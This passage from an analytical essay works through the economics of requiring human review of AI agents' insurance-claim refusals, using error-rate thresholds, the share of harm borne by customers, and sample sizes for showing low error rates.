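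The regulator can often reach the right conclusion with rough figures, though. Rearranging the condition shows the error rates at which review is worth having but missing:

r/(d·H) < p < r/(d·s·H)

The upper limit is 1/s times the lower one. For refusals, s is 0.1, so the range is tenfold, from 0.83% to 8.3%. A regulator who thought p was anywhere between 1% and 8% would correctly conclude that the insurer wouldn't review refusals even though review would be worthwhile. For the live database, s is 0.9 and the range is only from 0.060% to 0.067%, so review of that task will almost never be both worthwhile and missing.

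So the borne share matters more than a precise error rate, and a regulator can often estimate that share roughly from outside by asking whether the person harmed is a customer or a stranger, whether that person would notice the error, and how often such people complain or sue. The objection is therefore a good argument against a rule that sets a different amount of review for every task by formula, but a weak one against requiring review for broad categories such as refused claims.

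It has more force once agents improve. If only 0.5% of refusals were wrong, a $100 review would prevent $60 of harm on average, so a permanent duty to review would waste $40 per refusal. The regulator could let an insurer drop the review once it has shown that its error rate is below 0.83%, the break-even rate. Experts would have to check about 360 refusals and find no errors, by the same calculation that gave 59 answers for a 5% limit. At $100 each, those checks would cost about $36,000. An insurer with 5,000 refusals a year would save $500,000 a year on reviews and recover that cost in about a month. The regulator would have to choose which refusals to check, because the insurer could otherwise submit easy ones.

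A small insurer with 50 refusals a year would need seven years to collect that many, and its model would change long before then. Small insurers that use the same model in the same software could combine their samples, and a register would help them find each other. But the combined result would be reliable only if their claims were also similar. An insurer that covers coastal holiday homes, for example, could easily have an error rate well above the group's average.
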